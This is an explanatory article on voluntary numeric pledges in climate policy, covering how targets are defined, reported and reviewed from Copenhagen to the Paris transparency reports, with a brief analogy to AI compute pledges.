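# Voluntary Numeric Pledges with Measurement, Reporting and Review, from Climate Agreements to AI

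## What a voluntary numeric pledge is

A voluntary numeric pledge is a promise by a government or company to meet a numeric target by a set date, without accepting a legal duty to do so. Because the pledge specifies a number and a date, outsiders can, at least in principle, check whether it was kept. Much of the world's experience with such pledges comes from climate policy, where governments choose their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and accept common rules for measuring and reporting progress.

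The United States made a pledge of this kind in early 2010. A few weeks earlier, world leaders at a United Nations conference in Copenhagen had agreed on the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text under which developed countries would submit emissions targets for 2020. *Appendix I*, the list of those targets under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), lists the American target as a cut "in the range of 17%" from 2005 levels.

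The number in this pledge is 17 percent, qualified by the words "in the range of". The cut is measured against emissions in 2005, the baseline year, and is due by 2020. UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) sets out the reporting duty and the review. Developed countries agreed to put their cuts through measurement, reporting and verification (MRV), which means producing the emissions figure, disclosing it in an agreed form and having someone else check it. Governments also called for an assessment by 2015, halfway to the target date, which would cover the Accord as a whole rather than any one country's progress.

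Each of these parts could have been different. Australia measured its cuts from 2000, Kazakhstan from 1992 and the European Union from 1990. The American number also depended on a bill that the Senate never passed. The entry refers to "anticipated U.S. energy and climate legislation" and leaves the final target to be set after enactment. Canada promised the same 17 percent and tied its own figure to whatever the United States enacted.

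### Legal form, depth and structure

Being voluntary does less to determine a pledge's worth than critics often imply when they call one "merely voluntary". The legal scholar Kal Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separated three properties that people tend to conflate. Legal form is whether an agreement binds its parties under international law. Depth is how much it requires them to change, from a major shift in policy down to a restatement of what they already do. Structure is the arrangements for monitoring the parties and dealing with those that fall short. Depth and structure come in degrees, but Raustiala argues that an agreement is either legally binding or not. He notes that negotiators rarely, if ever, label their own texts "soft law", the scholars' term for something in between.

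The properties vary independently. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western and Soviet-bloc governments made human rights promises that were explicitly not law. Yet Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, counts it among the most successful human rights instruments, because regular review conferences focused international attention on the Soviet bloc and gave campaigners there something to organise around. The 2002 Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions between the United States and Russia is nearly the reverse. It was fully binding and set a numeric limit and a deadline for nuclear warheads, but it created no inspections of its own. It was also not very deep in Raustiala's sense, since it codified reductions the two presidents had already announced.

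Enforcement is also separate from legal force. Many treaties provide for no court or sanctions, and governments can punish conduct that breaks no law. Bodansky cites an American statute that allows trade sanctions against countries that undermine international conservation programmes, whether or not they have violated a legal rule.

*The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, offers a rival scheme that describes legalization in terms of obligation, precision and delegation (handing authority to a third party, such as a court). Including precision is useful here because numeric pledges are very precise. A pledge of "17 percent below 2005 by 2020" constrains a government more tightly than many vague treaty clauses, even though it creates no legal duty.

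### Why governments need an agreement at all

A stable climate is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, whether or not they helped protect it, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce the others'. A country that cuts emissions therefore bears the whole cost of the cuts but gets only a share of the benefit.

Suppose there are ten identical countries, and a cut costs the country making it 3 units and brings each of the ten 1 unit of benefit. Each cut gives the world a net gain of 7, but the country that makes it loses 2, whatever the other nine do. If each country considers only its own payoff, none of them cuts and all end up with zero, although each would have gained 7 if all had cut. If the other nine do cut, the tenth can free-ride, getting 9 by doing nothing instead of 7 by cutting too. In general, with *n* countries, a cost *c* and a benefit *b* to each, the problem arises whenever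 *b* < *c* < *nb*.

An agreement can help by making each country's effort depend on the efforts of others, and several of the Copenhagen pledges did so explicitly. The EU offered to cut emissions by 20 percent, or by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable cuts and developing countries contributed "adequately". Australia offered 5 percent unconditionally and up to 25 percent as part of an ambitious global deal. Japan offered 25 percent on the condition that all major economies took part. Russia offered 15 to 25 percent, depending partly on whether every major emitter accepted legally binding obligations. The logic is sound, but the pledges don't name anyone to decide whether another country's effort was comparable or adequate, so there was no agreed way to establish that the conditions for the higher offers had been met.

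### From Kyoto to Paris

Governments first tried to limit emissions through law. The 1992 UNFCCC was a treaty, but it framed the emissions goal for developed countries as an aim rather than an obligation. In 1997, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which gave industrialised countries binding targets that varied by country and that the parties had negotiated with one another. The targets amounted to an average cut of 5.2 percent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009). Developing countries had no targets, and the United States never joined. Bodansky writes that when the protocol came into force in 2005, its targets applied to countries with about a quarter of global emissions.

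Copenhagen was supposed to produce the successor. About 115 world leaders came, and many delegates hoped for a new treaty. Instead, on the final day, Barack Obama closed a deal, the Copenhagen Accord, with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. According to *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Copenhagen*, by the think tank C2ES, a draft that circulated when Obama announced the deal described the next year's goal as "a legally binding instrument", but the phrase was gone by the closing session. The United States and other countries wanted it back, while India and Saudi Arabia opposed it. A few governments, including Venezuela and Sudan, then refused to endorse a text that a small group had written without them. After a session of nearly 13 hours, the conference agreed only to "take note" of the Accord.

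The Accord nevertheless changed who set the targets. Each developed country now chose its own target level, base year and accounting rules (Bodansky 2010, *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*). Developing countries submitted their own actions, which were subject to lighter international checking. By 10 February 2010, more than ninety countries, which produced over 80 percent of global emissions, had submitted plans or asked to associate themselves with the Accord.

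That 80 percent is not directly comparable with Kyoto's quarter, which covers countries under a binding limit rather than countries that had written a letter. China, India, Brazil and South Africa sent in their plans without expressly associating themselves with the Accord. Bodansky also pointed out that the pledges together did not put the world on course to meet the Accord's own goal of staying below 2°C of warming. But for the first time, the major developing economies were listing national pledges in an international document and accepting some outside scrutiny of them.

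In 2010, in Cancún, governments brought the Copenhagen arrangement into the formal UN process, still without legal force. A year later, in Durban, they opened talks on a new agreement and argued over its legal form for more than 36 hours past the scheduled end of the conference. They settled on "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Both the EU and India could accept this because nobody knew exactly what the last option meant. The talks led to the Paris Agreement in 2015, a treaty that kept the self-chosen targets but renamed them nationally determined contributions (NDCs). Each party writes an NDC, reports on it, undergoes review and then pledges again, a cycle known as pledge and review.

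### Which Paris duties are binding

A treaty can contain clauses that are not legally binding. In the Paris Agreement, whether a clause is binding usually depends on its verb. "Shall" creates a duty, "should" makes a recommendation, and "will" expresses an expectation. Negotiators fought over each of these verbs. China, India and the United States had already rejected targets that countries would have a duty to "achieve", so the agreement could not impose that duty for NDCs. The EU proposed a duty to "implement" NDCs instead, but the United States refused that too. The last issue negotiators settled in Paris was a drafting error in the clause on economy-wide targets for developed countries, which said "shall" where they had meant "should".

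The table follows Bodansky's reading of the main provisions on emissions.

| What a party does | Article | Legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare, submit and maintain successive NDCs | 4.2 | Yes |
| Submit a new NDC every five years | 4.9 | Yes |
| Supply the information that others need to understand the NDC | 4.8 | Yes |
| Account for the NDC and avoid double counting | 4.13 | Yes |
| Report emissions and progress regularly | 13.7 | Yes |
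| Pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving the NDC's objectives | 4.2 | Disputed |
| Adopt an economy-wide absolute target (developed countries) | 4.4 | No, recommended |
| Reach the number in the NDC | None | No |

The disputed row matters most because it determines whether a government that makes no effort breaks the law. Bodansky reads the clause as falling short of an individual duty to implement or achieve an NDC, because parties need only "pursue" measures and lawyers generally took similar wording in the 1992 convention to create no obligation. Lavanya Rajamani disagrees. In *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, Rajamani (2016) describes a mix of "hard, soft and non-obligations" with blurred boundaries, and she finds in this clause a binding obligation of conduct, which is a duty to make an effort, not to succeed. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change*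 defends the same reading. Some lawyers go further and argue that an NDC can bind a state by itself, as a unilateral declaration.

In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice found that parties have a duty of conduct, which requires them to pursue measures capable of achieving the objectives in their NDCs. Advisory opinions do not themselves bind states, but this one carries considerable weight. Missing the number is still not in itself a breach, but failing to submit a pledge or to report on it is, and so, on the court's reading, is failing to make a serious attempt to meet it.

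### The argument over bindingness

Bodansky gives several reasons to think the pledges would work better if countries had a legal duty to meet them. A legislature usually has to approve a treaty, so ratification shows support beyond the government of the day. Officials who regard a rule as law feel more obliged to follow it. Other countries judge a broken treaty more harshly than a broken political promise. Legal commitments also become part of ministries' routines, and domestic campaigners can hold a government to them.

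For a government that isn't sure it can deliver, much of that list is a reason to stay out or promise less. Guzman argues in *The Design of International Agreements* that features that make a promise more credible raise compliance by increasing the losses from a violation, but the parties bear those larger losses whenever a violation happens anyway. The United States made a similar argument in Paris, and it also worried that the Constitution might require the Senate's consent to a binding target. Bodansky writes that far fewer countries would arguably have joined the Copenhagen Accord if its pledges had been binding.

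Governments can also reach informal agreements quickly, skip ratification and revise them later. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis this way. Informal promises also appeal to governments because they can be kept quiet and ambiguous, but a government that publishes a percentage and a date gives up both advantages.

Suppose that every participant promises to emit 10 percent less than it otherwise would. Using the coverage figures above, binding targets covering a quarter of world emissions, as under Kyoto, would cut world emissions by 2.5 percent if every country complied. Non-binding pledges covering four-fifths, as under Copenhagen, would promise a cut of 8 percent, and would achieve more than the binding targets if countries delivered more than about 31 percent of what they promised. But this comparison depends on the 10 percent figure, which is invented.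 Governments that write their own targets can choose ones they would have reached anyway, in which case even wide participation and perfect compliance would not reduce emissions.

The evidence does not settle the matter. Bodansky found no definitive answer in the empirical studies available in 2016, and Guzman and Meyer, in *International Soft Law*, report that scholars have not even agreed on why states use non-binding instruments. Many people believe that the United States and China would not have joined the Paris Agreement if its targets had been binding. Lawrence and Wong (2017), in *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*, call this a "narrative" about "perceived advantages", and some caution is fair, since we cannot observe what would have happened with binding targets. Governments nonetheless keep choosing non-binding agreements. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise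 of Nonbinding International Agreements*, find that these increasingly overshadow treaties and other binding agreements in American practice. Such frequent use is good evidence that non-binding agreements are convenient but rather weak evidence that they work.

### Why the design has come up for AI

The same design now comes up in discussions of AI because the problem looks similar to the one in climate. A company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time bears the full loss if it holds back, but shares any resulting safety with its rivals and the public. No treaty limits how capable AI systems may become, and governments or companies could probably agree on voluntary numbers sooner than on a treaty. Those numbers could limit compute, the computing power used to develop and run AI, which can be counted in chips, chip-hours or operations. The comparison with emissions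 is weakest here, because the same amount of compute can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. A pledge to use less compute therefore reduces risk only as far as compute tracks what the resulting models can do.

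## How the promised number is defined

A government that promises a percentage cut in emissions must also specify which gases and sectors the cut covers, the baseline it is measured against, the target year, whether the target is a single figure or a range, and whether it depends on any conditions. Each of these choices changes how much the country can emit and still meet its pledge.

### Coverage and dates

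China's Copenhagen pledge covered only carbon dioxide, so it excluded methane from the country's coal mines and rice fields. Such a narrow pledge can be easy to check but still leave out much of a country's emissions. Polluting activity may also shift from sectors the pledge covers to sectors it leaves out.

The Copenhagen pledges named a single year, 2020, whereas Kyoto's targets applied to a five-year period. The difference matters because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Suppose two countries each emit 100 units a year and promise to reach 80 in the tenth year. If one cuts by 2 units every year, it emits 890 units over the decade. If the other makes no cuts until the tenth year, it emits 980, or 10 percent more, yet both have kept the pledge.

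### Absolute, intensity and business-as-usual targets

An absolute target limits future emissions relative to those of a past year. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of economic output. A business-as-usual target limits emissions to a level below what a government projects for the target year if it adopts no new policies. At Copenhagen, the United States chose an absolute target, China an intensity target and Brazil a business-as-usual target.

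| Country | Pledge for 2020 | Emissions it allows in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In the range of 17% below 2005 | 0.83 × emissions in 2005 |
| China | Carbon dioxide per unit of output 40–45% below 2005 | 0.55 to 0.60 × emissions in 2005 × growth in output since 2005 |
| Brazil | 36.1–38.9% below projected emissions | 0.611 to 0.639 × projected emissions |

Only the American pledge lets an outsider calculate the permitted tonnage straight away from one historical figure. The choice of base year can still make a country's cut look larger. American emissions rose by roughly 16 percent between 1990 and 2005, so a cut of 17 percent from 2005 levels is a cut of about 4 percent from 1990 levels. An absolute target can also be too loose to require anything. Rogelj, Fricko and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the origin of Paris Agreement emission uncertainties*, judged that under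 some economic assumptions Russia could meet its first Paris pledge while emitting more than it would with no climate policy.

For China's pledge, the outsider also needs to know how fast the economy will grow. Emissions equal output multiplied by intensity, so if output grows at a rate *g* for *T* years while intensity falls by a share *r*, emissions end up at (1 + *g*)^*T* × (1 − *r*) times their starting level. The top of China's range is a 45 percent cut in intensity over 15 years. If the economy grows 7 percent a year, output multiplies by 1.07^15, or 2.76, and emissions may multiply by 2.76 × 0.55, or 1.52, a rise of about 52 percent. With growth of 10 percent a year they could rise by 130 percent, and with growth of 4 percent they would have to stay roughly flat.

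The pledge still required China to lower its intensity by an average of 3.9 percent a year for fifteen years. Whether that is ambitious depends on how fast intensity would have fallen anyway. There is a reasonable case for intensity targets in a fast-growing economy, where nobody can forecast output fifteen years ahead. Under an absolute target, a recession can produce the promised cut without any policy, and a boom can cause a country to miss the target despite serious effort. An intensity target removes most of that luck. But warming depends on total emissions, which an intensity target does not limit. The result also depends on the output statistics, so an upward revision of past growth can lower measured intensity without changing emissions. Similarly, proposals that AI companies cap the share of their compute going to a particular use would let the amount grow as long as the total grows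 too.

### How an inflated projection makes a pledge easier

One weakness of a business-as-usual target is that the government making the promise usually also writes the projection. Suppose a country would emit 100 units in the target year, but publishes a projection of 120 and promises to go 20 percent below it. It can keep that promise while emitting 96 units, which is a real cut of only 4 percent. In general, if the projection is too high by a share *i*, a promised cut of *r* shrinks to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 + *i*). The cut disappears when *i* reaches *r*/(1 − *r*), so a 25 percent overestimate cancels out a 20 percent pledge.

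Brazil promised a cut of more than 20 percent, so it would have taken a larger projection error to make its pledge meaningless. A hypothetical projection 20 percent too high would have reduced the low end of its range from 36.1 percent to about 23 percent. A high projection isn't necessarily dishonest, since forecasters may expect more growth than occurs. But outsiders can't easily tell an honest error from a deliberate one, because once a government has adopted new policies, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Brazil stated its pledge to one decimal place, which suggests far more precision than any ten-year projection can have.

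Together, these problems make it unclear what the pledges would achieve. Rogelj and his colleagues used a model of the world's energy and economy to run 144 scenarios, each based on a slightly different interpretation of the first round of NDCs. Global emissions in 2030 ranged from 47 to 63 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with a similar warming effect. The model put 2010 emissions at about 51 billion tonnes, so the pledges were consistent with either a rise or a fall from that level.

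Assumptions about population, growth and technology caused the largest part of the spread, mostly through intensity targets such as those of China and India. Estimates varied much less for regions that set targets against a past year, such as Europe and North America. Accounting choices caused some of the remaining spread. China had promised to expand renewable energy without saying how it would convert wind or solar electricity into a share of total energy. It could count the electricity itself or the larger amount of fuel that a power station would have burned to produce it. Rogelj and colleagues found that this choice alone could move the estimate for China's region by up to 30 percent. They thought simple technical clarifications could reduce the global uncertainty by about 10 percentage points. The rest came largely from how governments had chosen to frame their pledges, which such clarifications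 would not change.

### Ranges and conditions

A pledge stated as a range leaves a government room for error, but it also lets the government cite the high figure in speeches and the low one when its results are reviewed. Unless the pledge specifies what would trigger the higher figure, a reviewer can only hold the government to the lower one.

A condition is supposed to supply that trigger. At Copenhagen, the EU and several other parties made their higher offers depend on what other countries did. Many developing countries later made part of their Paris pledges depend on foreign money or technology. Rogelj and his colleagues found that uncertainty over whether such conditions would be met changed the 2030 estimates by 10 to 20 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, Pacific Asia, and the Middle East and North Africa.

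Conditions on a pledge are reasonable in principle, since a poor country may be unable to build what it promises without finance. But they need to be as precise as the target. If a government pledges "thirty percent with adequate support", people can argue afterwards about whether the support was adequate. Donors and critics could check the condition if the pledge were instead "thirty percent if we receive 2 billion dollars in grants by 2027, according to a named fund's accounts". Vague conditions are probably so common because they give the government an excuse if it misses the target.

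### What a Paris party has to disclose

Governments had very little guidance when they wrote their first NDCs. In December 2018, they agreed on a list of information that each party must supply so that others can understand its pledge. The list appears in UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018), usually cited as decision 4/CMA.1, and has seven headings:

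1. The reference point: the base year or other starting point, its value, the target as a number, the data sources, and the circumstances in which the party may revise the figures.
2. The time frame, including start and end dates and whether the target covers one year or several.
3. Scope and coverage, meaning the sectors and gases included.
4. The planning process behind the pledge.
5. Assumptions and methods, including how the party built any baseline, with which models and data, and whether it intends to trade emission cuts with other countries.
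6. Why the party considers its pledge fair and ambitious.
7. How the pledge contributes to the goals of the climate treaties.

This is an improvement, and World Resources Institute's *Technical Details* describes it as much more detailed than the 2015 guidance. A party that followed it fully would answer most of the questions that Rogelj's team had to settle by assumption. However, the duty applies only from the second NDC onward, and only to information that is "applicable" to the pledge. A government whose NDC lists policies but no overall target has no target year value to report.

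The decision also addresses inflated projections, though in mild terms. When parties account for their pledges, they should "strive to avoid overestimating or underestimating projected emissions", keep their methods consistent and report any changes. They may update a reference level to make it more accurate. The decision gives no test for whether a projection is honest.

It also does not restrict what a government may promise. Parties still choose the type of target, the baseline, the coverage and the percentage. Negotiators had planned to discuss the "features" of NDCs, the properties a pledge should have, but in 2018 they only noted that the Paris Agreement already outlined these and postponed further guidance for six years. C2ES (2024) pointed out that by the time the subject came up again, governments had far more experience of writing pledges and had completed a first collective review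 of progress.

The sixth heading is the weakest because each party judges its own pledge, and few governments will report that theirs is unfair or timid. Joeri Rogelj, quoted in Imperial College London's *COP30*, said in 2025 that there was "currently no clear way to measure and assess that ambition". He and his co-authors proposed a framework for doing so.

### Whether vague pledges promise less

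In *Commitment ambiguity and ambition in climate pledges*, Tørstad and Wiborg (2024) find that ambiguous NDCs are on average less ambitious than precise ones, and that the pattern holds mainly among democracies. They argue that countries less commonly combine a large headline number with vague terms that let them escape it.

They distinguish two sources of vagueness. Structural ambiguity arises when a government with poor statistics or few analysts doesn't know how much it can cut. Strategic ambiguity is deliberate. A government that privately expects to cut 10 percent may promise "10 to 20 percent depending on support" to look generous or keep its options open.

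Tørstad and Wiborg (2023) set out the model in full in an earlier working paper with the same title. The government picks a pledge *p* before it knows *q*, the cut it will actually achieve. It dislikes missing the pledge in either direction, but it multiplies the loss from falling short by a factor Ω. If voters, courts or other governments punish broken promises enough to push Ω above 1, the government pledges less than it expects to deliver. This safety margin grows as *q* becomes more uncertain.

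Suppose, for illustration, that the loss grows with the square of the miss and Ω is 4. A government that expects to cut either 18 or 22 percent, with equal chances, does best to pledge 18.8 percent. If the possible cuts are 10 and 30 percent, the expected cut is still 20 percent, but the best pledge drops to 14 percent. A government that cares more about looking ambitious than about falling short, with Ω below 1, would pledge more as its uncertainty grew. Strategic ambiguity comes in after the government has settled on its real target, when it decides how to present that target.

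To test this, the working paper scored the first NDCs on 20 characteristics, such as the type of target, the gases covered and any conditions, and combined the scores into three alternative indices of ambiguity. It measured ambition using estimates from *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges* (Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen, 2018) of how much the world would warm if every country matched a given country's level of effort. By that measure, India's pledge corresponds to 2.6°C, the EU's to 3.2°C and the US pledge to 4°C. The regressions covered 148 countries and controlled for income, fossil fuel revenues, vulnerability to climate change and form of government.

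Overall, the relationship between vagueness and ambition was weak. Vaguer pledges tended to be less ambitious on all three indices, but the result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level only on the simplest index, which weights the 20 characteristics equally, and it lost significance under a stricter method of choosing controls. The difference between democracies and autocracies was more robust and appeared with all three indices. Among the least democratic countries, vaguer pledges were if anything slightly more ambitious.

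A survey experiment with 766 people in Germany, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States gave some support to the idea that voters care whether promises are kept. Participants saw pairs of imaginary climate agreements and picked one from each pair. Raising an agreement's chance of success from 20 to 50 percent made people 25 percentage points more likely to pick it, while raising the promised cut from 20 to 40 percent added only 6 points.

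The published claim is also firmer than the one in the conference version. *Mitigation Ambiguity and Prudence in Climate Pledges* (Tørstad and Wiborg, 2021) reported negative but statistically insignificant results for every overall index. It also found that two kinds of vagueness, about gases other than carbon dioxide and about conditions on technology transfer, were associated with higher ambition. The emphasis on democracies came later. It is more worrying that the measure itself changed so much. Both versions mapped an equally weighted index of 20 characteristics, but they single out entirely different countries as most ambiguous. These include Angola, Iran and Russia in the conference version and Syria, Qatar and Cuba in the published one.

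The finding is suggestive at best, because it compares countries at one moment and can't separate ignorance from deliberate vagueness in any particular pledge. A government with little interest in climate policy might also put little work into its NDC, which would produce the same correlation even if prudence played no part. If the explanation is right, helping a country measure its emissions and estimate its options before it pledges could raise the number it is willing to promise.

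### A common unit or free choice

Some economists think the problem begins with letting each country define its own promise. In 2014, Martin Weitzman proposed that governments negotiate a single number for all of them, such as a minimum price on carbon emissions. Peter Cramton and his co-authors have argued for a similar approach.

Negotiating one common number is attractive because it makes every country weigh a joint cut. In the earlier example of ten identical countries, a cut costs the country making it 3 units and brings each of the ten countries 1. A country deciding alone therefore offers nothing, but it wants all ten to cut together because it would then gain 10 at a cost of 3. This holds provided that no country can lower its own share and still benefit from the others' cuts.

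A common price works better here than a common percentage cut, which would cost some economies little but be ruinous for others. With a common price, each emitter makes the cuts that cost less than the price and pays the price on its remaining emissions. Each government keeps the revenue it collects.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared ways of defining commitments in a laboratory experiment. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* describes the set-up. Groups of four people with different stakes negotiated by computer over a binding contract on their contributions to a common good. The instructions never mentioned climate change, and the players earned real money based on their decisions. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as in Paris. Others negotiated a package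 of commitments that varied by player, as in Kyoto, or a single minimum contribution for everybody. The single minimum did significantly and substantially better than the other two. It also did better in versions without outside enforcement, where players had to find it worthwhile to keep their word.

That is decent evidence that the form of a negotiation affects how much people offer, but much weaker evidence about governments. Four people at computers don't have to deal with parliaments, coal regions or fuel protests, and their contributions can be observed exactly. A carbon price is harder to observe because governments already tax, subsidise and regulate energy in dozens of ways. A government that introduced a carbon tax while cutting its fuel duty by the same amount could report a higher carbon price without changing what drivers pay.

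Countries also differ more than the simple example allows. Suppose one of the ten gains only 0.2 from each cut. Ten cuts then bring it 2 units for a cost of 3, so it prefers a common level of zero. If everyone must agree, it can keep the level at zero for all ten. The other nine, who would each gain 7 units, could easily afford to pay it a little over 1 unit to accept the cuts, but they would then have to negotiate the payments as well.

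The strongest case for free choice is political. The United States and China refused a legal duty to achieve even targets they would write themselves, and accepting a price set jointly with their rivals would be a considerably bigger commitment. Free choice also lets governments use pledges for purposes besides cutting emissions. *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges* lists shaping how others see them, gaining ground in negotiations and competing in green industry. Using pledges this way lowers their quality, but it is part of why governments make them.

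A more modest reform looks easier to achieve. Governments could keep choosing their own targets in any form, but also state the total emissions each target implies for each year, under a published growth assumption. China could keep its intensity target and Brazil its projection, while outsiders could add up the figures and see how much each depended on the growth forecast. The reform would show countries what others were promising, but it wouldn't give them a new reason to promise more, as a common price is meant to do.

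## How progress is measured and reported

Governments calculate most of their countries' emissions instead of measuring them directly. They take activity data, such as the tonnes of coal burned or the number of cattle kept, and multiply each figure by an emission factor, the average amount of gas released per unit of that activity. A national inventory adds up the results for all the sources a country covers, and the government compares the total with its pledge.

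### From a cattle census to a published report

Suppose a country has 5 million cattle, each releasing an average of 60 kilograms of methane a year. The herd then emits 300,000 tonnes of methane. Under the Paris rules a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the inventory entry is 8.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Both inputs could be wrong. If the census has a 10 percent margin of error and the emission factor a 40 percent margin, and the two errors are unrelated, the result has a margin of √(10² + 40²), or about 41 percent. The table adds a coal power sector to the same imaginary country. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

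| Source | Activity data | Emission factor | Emissions, million tonnes CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power | 10 million tonnes of coal, ±2% | 2.4 tonnes of CO₂ per tonne, ±5% | 24 ± 1.3 |
| Cattle | 5 million animals, ±10% | 60 kg of methane per animal, ±40% | 8.4 ± 3.5 |
| Total | | | 32.4 ± 3.7 |

The margin on the total is √(1.3² + 3.5²), or 3.7 million tonnes, about 11 percent. Cattle produce a quarter of the emissions but account for most of the uncertainty.

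If this country had promised a 10 percent cut, the cut would be smaller than the margin of error, but its reports could still show progress because much of the error repeats every year. If the government assumes that each animal emits 60 kilograms of methane and the true figure is 80, a 10 percent smaller herd still lowers both reported and actual emissions by 10 percent. The errors stop cancelling when the true emission factor changes. If farmers switched to a feed that lowers methane per animal, a government that still used 60 kilograms would report no improvement. It would also miss an increase in emissions if, for example, a gas network began to leak more.

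The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, publishes default emission factors for countries without their own data, along with more demanding methods that use national data or measurements. A country that relies on the defaults can report lower emissions if it keeps fewer cattle, but not if it reduces the emissions from each animal.

The government publishes its inventory as a set of tables and a document explaining the methods. It then files a biennial transparency report (BTR). According to UNFCCC's *Biennial Transparency Reports*, this covers the inventory, progress towards the NDC, policies, and financial and technical support. The first reports were due at the end of 2024 but contained data only up to 2022. Developed countries also publish inventories every year, but in other countries a rise in emissions in 2023 might not appear until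 the report due at the end of 2026.

### The Copenhagen compromise

Before Copenhagen, developed countries filed detailed annual emissions inventories, while developing countries rarely reported. When leaders met there in 2009, China's only official inventory covered 1994. The United States wanted outsiders to be able to check whether China was meeting its new pledge, but China saw this as an intrusion on its sovereignty.

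The Copenhagen Accord was a compromise on verification. Developing countries would measure, report and verify their own actions and publish the results every two years. They would also accept "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. Only actions supported by foreign money would be subject to full international verification. With this wording, the American government could tell its critics that others would examine China's figures, while the Chinese government could still assure its own critics that nobody would verify them.

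Developed countries set themselves a goal of mobilising 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 for developing countries, and the Accord tied that goal to "transparency on implementation".

Later UN decisions turned the compromise into two parallel systems. Developed countries filed biennial reports and underwent "international assessment and review". Developing countries filed biennial update reports and went through the consultations, where participants could not discuss whether a country's policies were appropriate. This got the large developing countries to report regularly for the first time, but outsiders could not easily compare the two groups' figures.

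### One framework with room for weak capacity

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement replaced the two systems with one, the enhanced transparency framework. Governments agreed the detailed rules in December 2018 in decision 18/CMA.1. The rules apply to all parties, but a developing country that lacks the capacity to meet certain requirements may follow looser ones. For example, it can report on three gases instead of seven, use an inventory three years old instead of two, or describe its uncertainties in words instead of calculating them.

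Each country decides whether it needs this flexibility. It must state which provisions it uses, explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will improve, but the experts who review its report may not challenge the decision. The least developed countries and small island states can also choose whether and when to file.

UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) found that 47 of the 66 developing countries that filed early had applied at least one of the 12 flexibility provisions, which allow looser reporting. Common reasons were a lack of national data, weak coordination between agencies and unclear rules on sharing data.

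This seems a better arrangement than Copenhagen's. A poor country can start with a rough inventory and improve it, and a large developing country can no longer rely on a separate set of rules. But a government may leave out the uncertainty calculation, so the inventories likely to have the widest margins of error may be published without those margins stated.

### The filing record

The first biennial transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter Issue 2* (2025) counts 88 parties that filed on time and 22 more that filed by the end of September 2025. *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* (2025), a working paper from Germany's Öko-Institut, counts 86 that filed on time and 12 others that sent related information without a report. On either count, fewer than half of the parties met the deadline. India filed an update report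 in the old format on 30 December, according to Hindustan Times' *Transparency reports show huge finance gap but progress on Paris Agreement* (2025).

The total had reached 137 by October 2026, covering about 85 percent of global emissions, as WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) reports. But that total mixes countries that had to file with countries that didn't. UNFCCC's *PAICC17 Meeting Report* (2026), from the committee that oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement's procedural duties, separates them as of 10 July 2026:

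| Group | Parties | Had filed |
|---|---|---|
| Obliged to report | 119 | 105 (88%) |
| Least developed countries and small island states | 75 | 28 (37%) |

Nearly nine in ten of the countries legally required to report eventually did so, although there was no penalty for failing to. Many reports were more than a few weeks late, and 14 countries still owed at least one mandatory item eighteen months after the deadline. Comparing these countries with those for which reporting was optional doesn't isolate the effect of the legal duty, because the second group is also among the countries with the fewest staff and the least money.

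The committee can write to governments and invite them to consultations. In July 2026 it noted that 12 parties had not answered any of its notifications, though each owed a report, a new NDC or both. Its members disagreed about whether to name the 12 publicly and postponed the question to their next meeting.

Many submissions were also incomplete. By 15 April 2025, 109 parties had sent at least one component of a report. Of these, 98 had sent inventory tables, but only 82 had sent the document explaining them. Without that document, outsiders can't retrace how officials calculated a country's total. Tables for tracking NDCs came from 84 parties, and tables on financial and technical support from only 66, although developing countries aren't required to supply the latter.

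The 2025 synthesis could assess progress towards NDCs for 79 parties and found that 50 had made initial progress towards their 2030 targets. The 2026 edition raised that count to 61. Both figures rely on governments' own reports for 2020 to 2022, a period that began with the pandemic's sharp fall in activity.

Lack of staff explains some of the gaps. The Commonwealth's *Commonwealth Countries’ First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* found that 23 of its 56 member countries had filed on time, and cited shortages of capacity and resources. At a UN workshop described in allAfrica's *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability At Sb62*, Ricardo Urlate of Conservation International, an environmental charity, complained of a "big dependency" on "very expensive experts from outside". A ministry that hires consultants for one report may have to hire them again two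 years later. In Rwanda, the environment authority and a mathematics institute instead trained more than 50 staff in skills such as compiling inventories.

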